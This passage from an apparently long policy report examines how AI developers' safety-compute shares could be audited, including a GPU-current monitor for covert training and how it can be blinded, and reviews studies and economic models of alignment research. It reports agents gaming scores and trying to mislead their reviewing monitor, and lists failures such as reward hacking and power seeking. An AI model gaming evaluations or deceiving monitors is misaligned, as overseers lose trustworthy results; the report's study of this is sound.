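Those records must cover partners' data centres as well as the developer's own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half. A developer could therefore look for capacity elsewhere to keep experiments out of its own logs. Contracts and payments might reveal such an arrangement, but an auditor would have to ask for them.

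Even honest companies' payment records can differ in which compute they cover. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the computing capacity that cloud partners such as Amazon use to serve its models. OpenAI, at least before 2026, didn't pay for the equivalent capacity and booked only 20% of the revenue as its own. An audit based on payments would therefore have included this compute for Anthropic but missed it for OpenAI. That would change safety's share of all compute, though not its share of research compute.

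Common accounting rules could remove such differences. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in laws that depend on it. They propose seven principles for standards that would be harder to game, that different companies could apply consistently, and that would not discourage companies from reducing risks. A rule for safety shares would also need to avoid discouraging risk reduction. If it made companies count every test of a model as capability work, for example, they could raise their safety share by testing less.

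Physical measurements could help confirm the logs without relying on the company's word. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the electric current a GPU draws shows what it is doing. Using a coil outside the chip, he recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training a model or running one (inference). He then fitted a statistical model only to the readings from permitted work, which was idling and inference, so that anything unusual would raise an alarm.

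This model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five different ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor also depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

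An auditor could use such a monitor to confirm that chips listed as idle or as serving customers aren't training models. That check is worth making because in Dean and Larsen's example, idle chips account for 7% of compute, more than all non-capability research. But the monitor wouldn't reveal the purpose of a job. Chips would probably draw current similarly whether they were teaching a model not to blackmail people or to write better software. Chips that are running a model also may not be serving customers, because reinforcement learning involves running the model to produce practice attempts.

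An auditor who sees only totals could easily miss deliberate cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which considers agreements between hostile states, argues that figures such as the split between training and inference can't rule out covert development. It calls for evidence of each computing job, recorded in a form the operator can't replace later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) looks for ways to add such checks quickly to existing data centres.

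An auditor of a single company has an easier task than a rival government, because the auditor can question employees and may be able to call on the courts. Some of the same precautions would still help. For example, the company could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. Managers then couldn't rewrite July's entries in September without the auditor noticing.

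### The penalty for a false figure

How much a company risks by lying depends on where it publishes its figures. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial filings or reports under a dedicated regulation.

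| Where the company publishes | Maximum penalty | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company blog | No fixed penalty | The company decides what to include and when to stop |
| SB 53 safety framework | Civil fine of $1 million per violation | The fine is small compared with spending on compute |
| US securities filing | For wilful falsehoods, $25 million for the company, and $5 million and 20 years in prison for an individual | The requirement to file mainly affects companies with publicly traded securities |

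For the developer imagined earlier, a $1 million fine is one eight-thousandth of its $8 billion annual research compute budget. SB 53 also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. That protects honest mistakes, but the boundary between safety and capability is vague enough for a company to defend many self-serving classifications as reasonable.

Securities law is a stronger deterrent because executives can face prison and investors can sue. It now applies to Anthropic's filings. But a false statement generally breaks the law only if it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and a company could argue that investors didn't care whether safety received 4% or 6% of research compute. If a regulation required the figure, a false report could be an offence whether or not it affected the share price.

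Dean and Larsen also recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company has not used outside compute to evade the count or misclassified capability work. A company that had done either would then be making a false statement, not just omitting something. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures for themselves. They concede that executives might lie anyway, or that employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

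Employees could expose some lies about the figures. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees. Interviews would be particularly useful for checking a safety share, because people who work on a project usually know why their managers wanted it.

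### Who would do the checking?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices, which could include a compute audit. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, has already audited Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It does accept credits for using the models of six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

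Free audits probably won't be enough if every large developer needs one every two weeks. Brundage has raised the possibility of pooled industry funding, which would make an auditor less dependent on any one company's goodwill. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the code that shows what a project was for may also be a trade secret. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens argues on AVERI's site for secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where auditors can examine sensitive material under agreed limits. She sees them as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

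Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, monitor the measures it introduced in September 2026, including its allocation of compute. They hadn't started when the company published the July figures, so the 6% was its own estimate. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data doesn't confirm the 6% either, because the estimate WSOC-TV reported was of how fast the company's models were improving.

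Embedded evaluators could see things that an auditor might miss in the logs. At OpenAI, they could have recorded the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, and the refusals, as they happened. Kahn had to reconstruct them later from anonymous accounts. But evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation may fear losing access if they publish something embarrassing. A contract that guaranteed their access for a fixed period, and their right to publish, would reduce that fear.

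At Anthropic, the evaluators could start with the logs for 13 to 20 July. They could sample 30 of the jobs labelled safety, read the code and ask the owners what each job was for. If every job fitted the label, the 6% figure would probably be roughly correct under Anthropic's own rules. They could also use the same logs to determine what Anthropic's 12% figure measures.

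## Does more compute or staff bring more alignment progress?

More compute brings more alignment research when a benchmark can score the results and each experiment is short. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. There is much less evidence that more compute helps with harder problems, or with the later steps of turning a research finding into a less dangerous model.

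### What limits safety research?

Extra resources speed up research only if they relieve whatever is slowing it down. Suppose a project needs 10 weeks of a researcher's thought and then 10 weeks of computing. Doubling the team's chips would cut the project from 20 weeks to 15, but even unlimited chips couldn't cut it below 10. Researchers disagree about whether the scarcest resource is compute, skilled people, good ideas, access to the strongest models, or time before a release.

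Leike's complaint in 2024 that his team at OpenAI struggled for compute is the best-known evidence that more compute would bring more alignment progress. Two years later, at Anthropic, he co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), which describes alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers" because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Both statements can be true, since one company's safety team can be short of chips while another's is short of people. Wen and colleagues expect that once agents can propose and run experiments, the main shortage will be of good tests for the agents to work against.

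The shortage is mainly of experienced people. MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Newcomers are plentiful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A developer that hired 50 of these graduates would immediately raise its staff share, but might get little extra research if nobody had time to supervise them.

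Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the bottleneck is judgement, which includes turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. Africa expects AI to keep rapidly taking over the technical execution but not to replace that judgement within 18 months, and so concludes that funders should stop paying for more capacity to carry out experiments. Anthropic is more optimistic about its models, saying that Claude already proposes research directions and solves open-ended problems, according to a June 2026 Semafor report.

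Some experiments also need access that developers don't sell. MATS Research recommends giving researchers access to production codebases, and one experiment by Chen and colleagues used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic never released. A developer's own staff can get such access much more easily, so this limit mostly affects outside researchers.

Anthropic has also argued that safety research needs time. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, the company says it wants the world to have the option of a pause "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". Within a company, a team with all the chips it wants still can't finish a six-month study if managers release the model after three months. The time available depends on who can delay a release, which is why the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the company's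 safety advisers.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, criticises developers' plans to have AI do most of the alignment research. It argues that structural barriers hold this research back more than the models' lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If so, a developer can't safely postpone safety work until its models improve and then catch up with a burst of compute.

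Most of this evidence is interviews and informed opinion. Experiments in which AI agents do researchers' work test the question more directly, because the developer uses compute to produce research.

### The study of ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one failure at a time, each a behaviour that researchers already knew how to test for.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce |
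|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request hidden in a manipulative prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions planted in data the model is processing |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false |
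| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what the model doesn't know |

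Four agents first surveyed the research on the failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum where the others could build on it.

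The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also used a monitoring model to check the code and reject any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

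The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Models trained with the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Automated audits, in which another model tried to provoke the failure in conversation, showed improvement in almost every case.

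This work took little compute. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure. Training took half an hour per method, or about 75 GPU-hours per failure, not counting the compute for scoring the models and running the agents. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours cost at most $960.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

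This result doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could see each score and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so any agent idea that did both would beat them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading developers, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas.

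Anthropic's headline comparison for deception overstates the difference between Claude and the human researchers. Claude closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's methods. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

A second experiment bears on whether a lack of ideas limits progress. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had found in April that agents made faster progress when each started from a different assigned direction. Neither result weakens Africa's view much, because in both studies people had already chosen the problem and built the tests, which is the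 work Africa thinks still requires human judgement.

### Which problems can compute now solve?

Developers can now turn compute into safety research on problems that have a trustworthy score, quick experiments and failures common enough to measure. A study by Wen and colleagues supports this. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the difference. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the difference. Nine AI agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

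The agents in both studies sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that future ones might tamper with the scoring or hide their failed runs.

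The same approach would need far more compute and time if experiments were slow. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days on one chip instead of half an hour, 150 trials would need 10,800 GPU-hours, and five agents each running one trial at a time would take 90 days. Extra compute would then be more valuable, because the agents could run more trials at once. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment research may fall behind capability research on such problems, since feedback on capability is easier to get.

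More compute doesn't help in the same way with failures that nobody knows how to test for, because the agents have no score to improve. They can still write papers about these problems, but people have to judge whether the papers are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that this research will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss. Agents trained to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and those mistakes may not resemble human ones. Many agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. A developer that doubled its compute for this work could get twice as many papers and become wrongly confident that its model is safe.

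### From a finding to a safer model

A method that works in an experiment may still fail in a real product. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' better methods, which had recovered 78% of the difference in the original experiment, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one way of eliciting the model's preferences, and they suspect it was a poor one. They also concluded that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

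Chen and colleagues had more success with the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the agents chose this set by its score on the same audit, so the 65% may overstate its effect. The audit also left out other failures that Anthropic's own training has to deal with, such as political bias.

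Some findings reach products. Anthropic's work on blackmail, which Leike described, changed the Claude models that customers use. But this is one example that the company chose to publicise, so it doesn't show what fraction of safety research leads to a safeguard. A developer may also leave a working safeguard unused because it is slow, costs too much or annoys customers.

The last link, from safeguards to lower risk, has the least evidence. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them before a model is released. Even a lasting improvement on ten known failures might not prevent an unfamiliar one in a more capable model. Anyone building an economic model of the best safety share, as Gan does, therefore has to assume how much danger a unit of safety compute removes.

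### No developer publishes both figures over time

No AI developer appears to have published both its safety share and an outcome measure over time. Anthropic came closest in September 2026, when, as KSL.com reported, it disclosed the 6% safety share for a week in July and the rate at which monitors blocked its agents' actions in August. One figure for each, from different months, isn't enough to tell whether the two change together.

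The blocking rate would be hard to interpret even if it were reported over time, because a fall could mean that the agents were behaving better or that the monitors were missing more. Infobae quotes Anthropic as hoping to correlate inputs such as compute with outputs such as capabilities, but a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one. OpenAI may supply some of the missing outcome data. It said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released the first six.

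A series would also need to cover several generations of models. Research done in spring may first affect a model released in autumn, so comparing safety shares with outcomes in the same quarter could hide a real benefit. Developers may also respond to problems by spending more on safety. If a company discovered in July that its agents had attacked another firm and then doubled its safety compute, its worst incidents and its highest safety share would fall in the same quarter, which could be misread as evidence that safety research causes incidents. The choice of outcome matters too, because many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied could improve without any safety work.

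### Why a very low share is stronger evidence than a high one

Without such a series, an observer can still treat a safety share as weak evidence of progress. In an invented example, the observer initially sees a 30% chance that a developer is making good progress on alignment. Of the developers making good progress, 50% have a high share, but so do 40% of the others, because a company can waste compute or relabel it. Only 5% of those making good progress have a very low share, compared with 30% of the others, because most alignment research needs some resources.

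Bayes' rule gives the updated belief after a high share:

(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.15 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 35%

After a very low share it gives:

(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.015 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 7%

A high share therefore raises the observer's belief by only five percentage points, while a very low one lowers it by 23.

The asymmetry depends entirely on the assumed percentages. The table changes one of them at a time.

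| Share observed | How often, with good progress | How often, without it | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| High, where strict audits prevent most relabelling | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Very low | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| Very low, where good research often needs few chips | 25% | 30% | 26% |

If audits are strict, a high compute share is strong evidence, provided that the compute counted also tends to produce good research. A very low share is hardly evidence at all if much of the best work is theory. Theory could plausibly make up much of the best work for a small group of mathematicians, but this is much less plausible for a developer that plans to have thousands of AI agents do its alignment research.

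## How large should the share be?

No economic model gives a well-founded safety share, but several show what the right share depends on. In the most detailed one, Gan's model of a single developer, the best constant share is about 15% of all compute. A share that starts above a third and falls to 5% does better. Both results depend on assumptions Gan had to make about how dangerous AI is, how much safety research reduces the danger, and how much service customers may lose.

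### Gan's model, step by step

Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. In the model, a regulator divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and customers to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
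| F | Capability of the best model | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| K | The developer's total compute | Doubles every six months |
| x, s, i | Shares for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% |
| φ(F) | Speed of capability research when models of capability F help with it | Rises tenfold |
| ε | How strongly the pace of research responds to compute | ½ |
| S | Safety knowledge gained so far | Starts at 0 |
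| σ | Safety knowledge gained per month at a 5% share | 0.086 |
| h(F) | Danger per month of having a model of capability F | Rises with F |
| k(F) | Danger of each further step in capability | Rises with F |

Capability advances at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

With ε = ½, the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving the research share reduces the pace to √½, or 71%, of what it was. This extends the takeoff period from 18 months at the baseline shares to only 22.1 months, because growth in total compute makes up for part of the cut.

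Safety knowledge grows each month by:

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff learn by studying models already in use. The second part has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Safety knowledge reduces all later danger:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

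At a 5% share, S reaches 1.55 by month 18, which cuts the danger at that point to 21% of what it would be with no safety knowledge. At a 14.8% share, S reaches 2.11 and the danger falls to 12% of that same baseline.

H is the total danger over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, meaning with the baseline shares throughout, that chance is 75%. Gan took this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range from 25% to 75%.

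### The best shares in the model

The regulator may reduce the value of the services customers receive during the takeoff period by at most 11.5%, or about two months' worth. It also may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

The table shows the best rules Gan found when all the extra safety compute comes from customers. Gan reports every figure except the two-stage one in the last column, which follows from Gan's formulas.

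| Rule | Safety share of all compute | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Timing matters a good deal. Under Gan's formulas, the two-stage rule drops to 5% at about month 12. Because the developer's compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, this rule gives safety about 14.1% of the total, slightly less than the constant rule does, but still lowers the risk by another 5.5 percentage points. Knowledge gained early provides protection from then on, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early, because there is less compute to sell and the models are weaker.

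But the advantage of early spending depends partly on the baseline's questionable assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount. Under that assumption, a developer that gives safety 15 of its 100 units of compute learns as much in a month as one that gives it 120 of 800. If experiments need a certain number of chips, early spending produces less learning than the model implies.

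Gan also assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research no faster. If safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period, it might no longer be best to spend early relative to customers' use, and a developer would then have reason to keep its safety share high until the end. Such a gain is conceivable, since AI agents can already run some alignment experiments on their own.

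### Who should give up the compute?

The extra safety compute could also come from capability research. Starting from the constant rule, moving one percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. It removes 25% more danger than moving a point from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. (Slower progress also means more time exposed to each level, but in the baseline this effect is smaller.)

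The delay also affects customers, because they have to wait longer for better models and possibly for more compute. Once the takeoff period is over, the developer no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use all of them, their share jumps to 95%, and each month of delay deprives them of a lot of service. In that case, customers lose 68% more service when a percentage point of compute is taken from capability research than when it is taken from them directly. Since taking it from capability research removes only 25% more danger, the compute should come from customers.

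If the freed chips are no use to customers, perhaps because the developer built them into systems designed for training, the customers' share stays at 45%. Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research then harms customers about 6% less than taking it from their share, and it reduces danger more, so the developer should take compute from capability research as well.

Taking extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers' share of compute after the takeoff period would be above 63.5%. Below that threshold, the reverse is true. Changing Gan's assumptions one at a time moves this threshold a lot.

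| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Extra services lose their value to customers faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
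| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| Risk at full speed is anywhere from 5% to 90% | 63.5% |

If the threshold is above 100%, taking from capability research always does less harm than taking from customers. This happens, for example, when customers have already given up so much that each further cut hurts them badly. A large research share has a similar effect, because losing one percentage point then slows research less.

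Real developers fall on both sides of the 64% threshold for the research share. Above it, capability research should give up compute regardless of how much customers can use. Anthropic is probably above the threshold, based on its 2026 accounts. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the advice for OpenAI could have changed within a year.

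At the baseline, the source of the compute affects the risk less than the timing does. Letting the twelve-stage rule also cut capability research lowers the risk by at most 0.9 percentage points. That reduction can reach 8.5 points when capability research starts with 65% of compute, so the source matters most for developers that already devote a large share of their compute to capability research.

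### When safety work also advances capability

Gan also tests a case with capability spillover, in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. In this case, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% speeds up capability research by about 2%.

In the model, faster progress allows a larger safety share. It brings customers better AI models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose, so the regulator can move more compute into safety.

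But the regulator may not know how large the spillover is. A regulator who fixed the share at 14.5% without knowing about the spillover would end up with a risk of 58.7%, while a better-informed choice among the constant rules would have lowered it to about 53.2%. Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research does much less harm to the choice. Among the constant shares Gan tested, with customers able to use all the freed compute, 14.5% was best whether that productivity was a quarter of the baseline or one and a half times the baseline.

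Sorting dual-purpose work correctly therefore matters for choosing a share as well as for reporting one. But the one-fifth spillover is an assumption, and the model has only one developer. In a real race, safety work that sped up one company might lead its rivals to speed up too, which would weaken the case for a larger share.

### What Gan had to assume

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in the units the model uses. Gan infers it from another judgement in the AI Futures Project's example, that strict safety rules could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. The twelve-stage rule leaves a risk of 43% if the pause would instead reduce the risk to 30%, and 58% if the pause would reduce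 it only to 50%.

A bigger error would matter far more. If the underlying danger is as Gan assumes but safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk at full speed is 97.9%. Raising the safety share to 14.5% lowers it to 96.8%, a reduction of about one percentage point, compared with 17 points in the baseline. The best constant share Gan tested is still 14.5%, even though it reduces the risk so little.

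The recommended share also doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. When customers give up all the extra compute, the best constant share is 14.8% whether the risk at full speed is 5% or 90%, because the regulator always uses up the whole allowance for lost services. That allowance is a policy choice, and it largely determines the recommended share. The table shows constant rules under which customers give up all the extra compute, with shares calculated from Gan's formula for customers' losses.

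| Services customers may lose | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute | Risk, if 75% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 22.8% | 57.7% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 47.8% | 31.2% |

To choose between these rows, a regulator would have to decide how much a lower risk of catastrophe is worth.

### How much is a lower risk worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approaches the question as economists approach road safety, by putting a dollar value on lowering the risk of death. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to Covid-19, which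 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

His model assumes that AI will be developed and that it carries a single risk of killing everyone, which comes due in ten years. In the baseline the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, a total of 1.58 years' GDP. The remaining risk would be:

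0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^1.58 ≈ 0.67%

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of all runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

However, the baseline result in this March 2025 draft is inconsistent with the value the draft places on life. Jones values an average remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is then worth about 0.6 years of consumption per person but costs 1.58 years of income. The likely cause is that the equation measures income in ten-year units but the value of life in single years. The same mismatch would inflate the averages from the simulations.

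With consistent units, the best level of spending is zero in Jones's baseline, which assumes a 1% risk, and about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are about right, his case for heavy spending holds. At a 1% risk, it holds only if spending is much more effective than he assumes or future generations are given a lot of weight.

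Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. But their figure is the most that society should give up to make a good outcome certain, and no safety programme can guarantee one.

None of these percentages can be converted into a share of a developer's compute. US GDP is roughly $29 trillion, so 1% of it is about $290 billion a year. A developer with a research budget of $10 billion could spend all of it on safety, and that would be only 0.03% of GDP. Jones's argument is more relevant to public spending, and he ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. He also told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what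 the right number was.

### Why competing companies would choose less

In Gan's model, the developer does what the regulator decides. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what companies would choose for themselves. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the company down.

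Suppose a company values winning the race at 100 and a catastrophe at −200. Moving one unit of compute from safety to speed raises its chance of winning by two percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by half a point. The expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is 1, so the company moves the unit. If its only rival does the same, neither is more likely to win, but the chance of catastrophe has risen by one point and each company is worse off by 2.

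Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this pressure grows with the number of companies. If the same total resources are divided among more companies, each puts a smaller share into safety. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

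Whether extra resources help depends on the same critical number of companies. If there are fewer companies than that, giving each one more resources lowers the risk of doom from AGI, because they put enough of the increase into safety, but if there are more, it raises the risk. In both cases AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

In the model, a company's credible commitment to more safety and slower progress can also do good beyond that company, because its rivals should slow down too. OpenAI's promise of 20% could hardly have had this effect, because rivals had no way to tell whether the company was keeping it.

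In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan separates the incentive to race into impatience, the harm a company's risk does to others, and the contest for the prize. If rivals promised to slow down, the contest would weaken, but each company would still have reason to ignore the harm it might do to everyone else.

This research gives a reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety, but no estimate of the shortfall. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat safety as something that resources can produce, but they don't estimate how much safety a given amount of resources produces.

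### Is there support for a quarter or a third?

Some proposals would set the minimum at a round figure such as a quarter or a third of research resources. Gan's results seem at first to support these figures. The constant share, 14.8% of all compute, equals 22.8% of research compute, which is close to a quarter. The first stage of the two-stage rule sets the share at 34% of research compute, just over a third.

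The match is a coincidence. It results from Gan's choice to let customers lose 11.5% of services. Tripling that allowance raises the constant share to 38% of research compute. Gan presents the 11.5% as a policy setting and doesn't claim it is the right one.

Using Jones's value of life to set the allowance would raise the share substantially. In Gan's milder scenario, the constant rule lowers the risk from 25% to 16.3%. If losing control of AI were as bad as everyone dying, that reduction would be worth about $870,000 to each American. In exchange, customers would lose about two months of one company's services. A regulator who accepted both Jones's and Gan's assumptions should let customers lose far more, and the safety share could approach half of research compute.

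A much smaller share would be right if the risk were tiny or if extra compute barely improved safety. The second is a serious possibility for failures that nobody knows how to test for. Extra compute might also help one kind of safety research but barely help another, and a single share for all safety research would then hide the most important decision, which is how to divide the compute between them.

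Gan's timing result is another reason to doubt any constant figure. Under the two-stage rule, safety gets 34% of research compute for about a year and 9% for the remaining six months. A constant legal minimum of 25% would be too low in the first stage and too high in the second. If safety research instead became much more productive as models improved, the same minimum could be too low at the end.

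## Who has proposed a minimum safety share, and how would it work?

The best-known call for a minimum safety share came in 2023, when 25 researchers asked technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much more detailed plan, suggesting that US law could eventually require developers to spend 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. Neither the EU's code of practice for AI nor California's SB 53 sets a minimum share.

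### The call for one third

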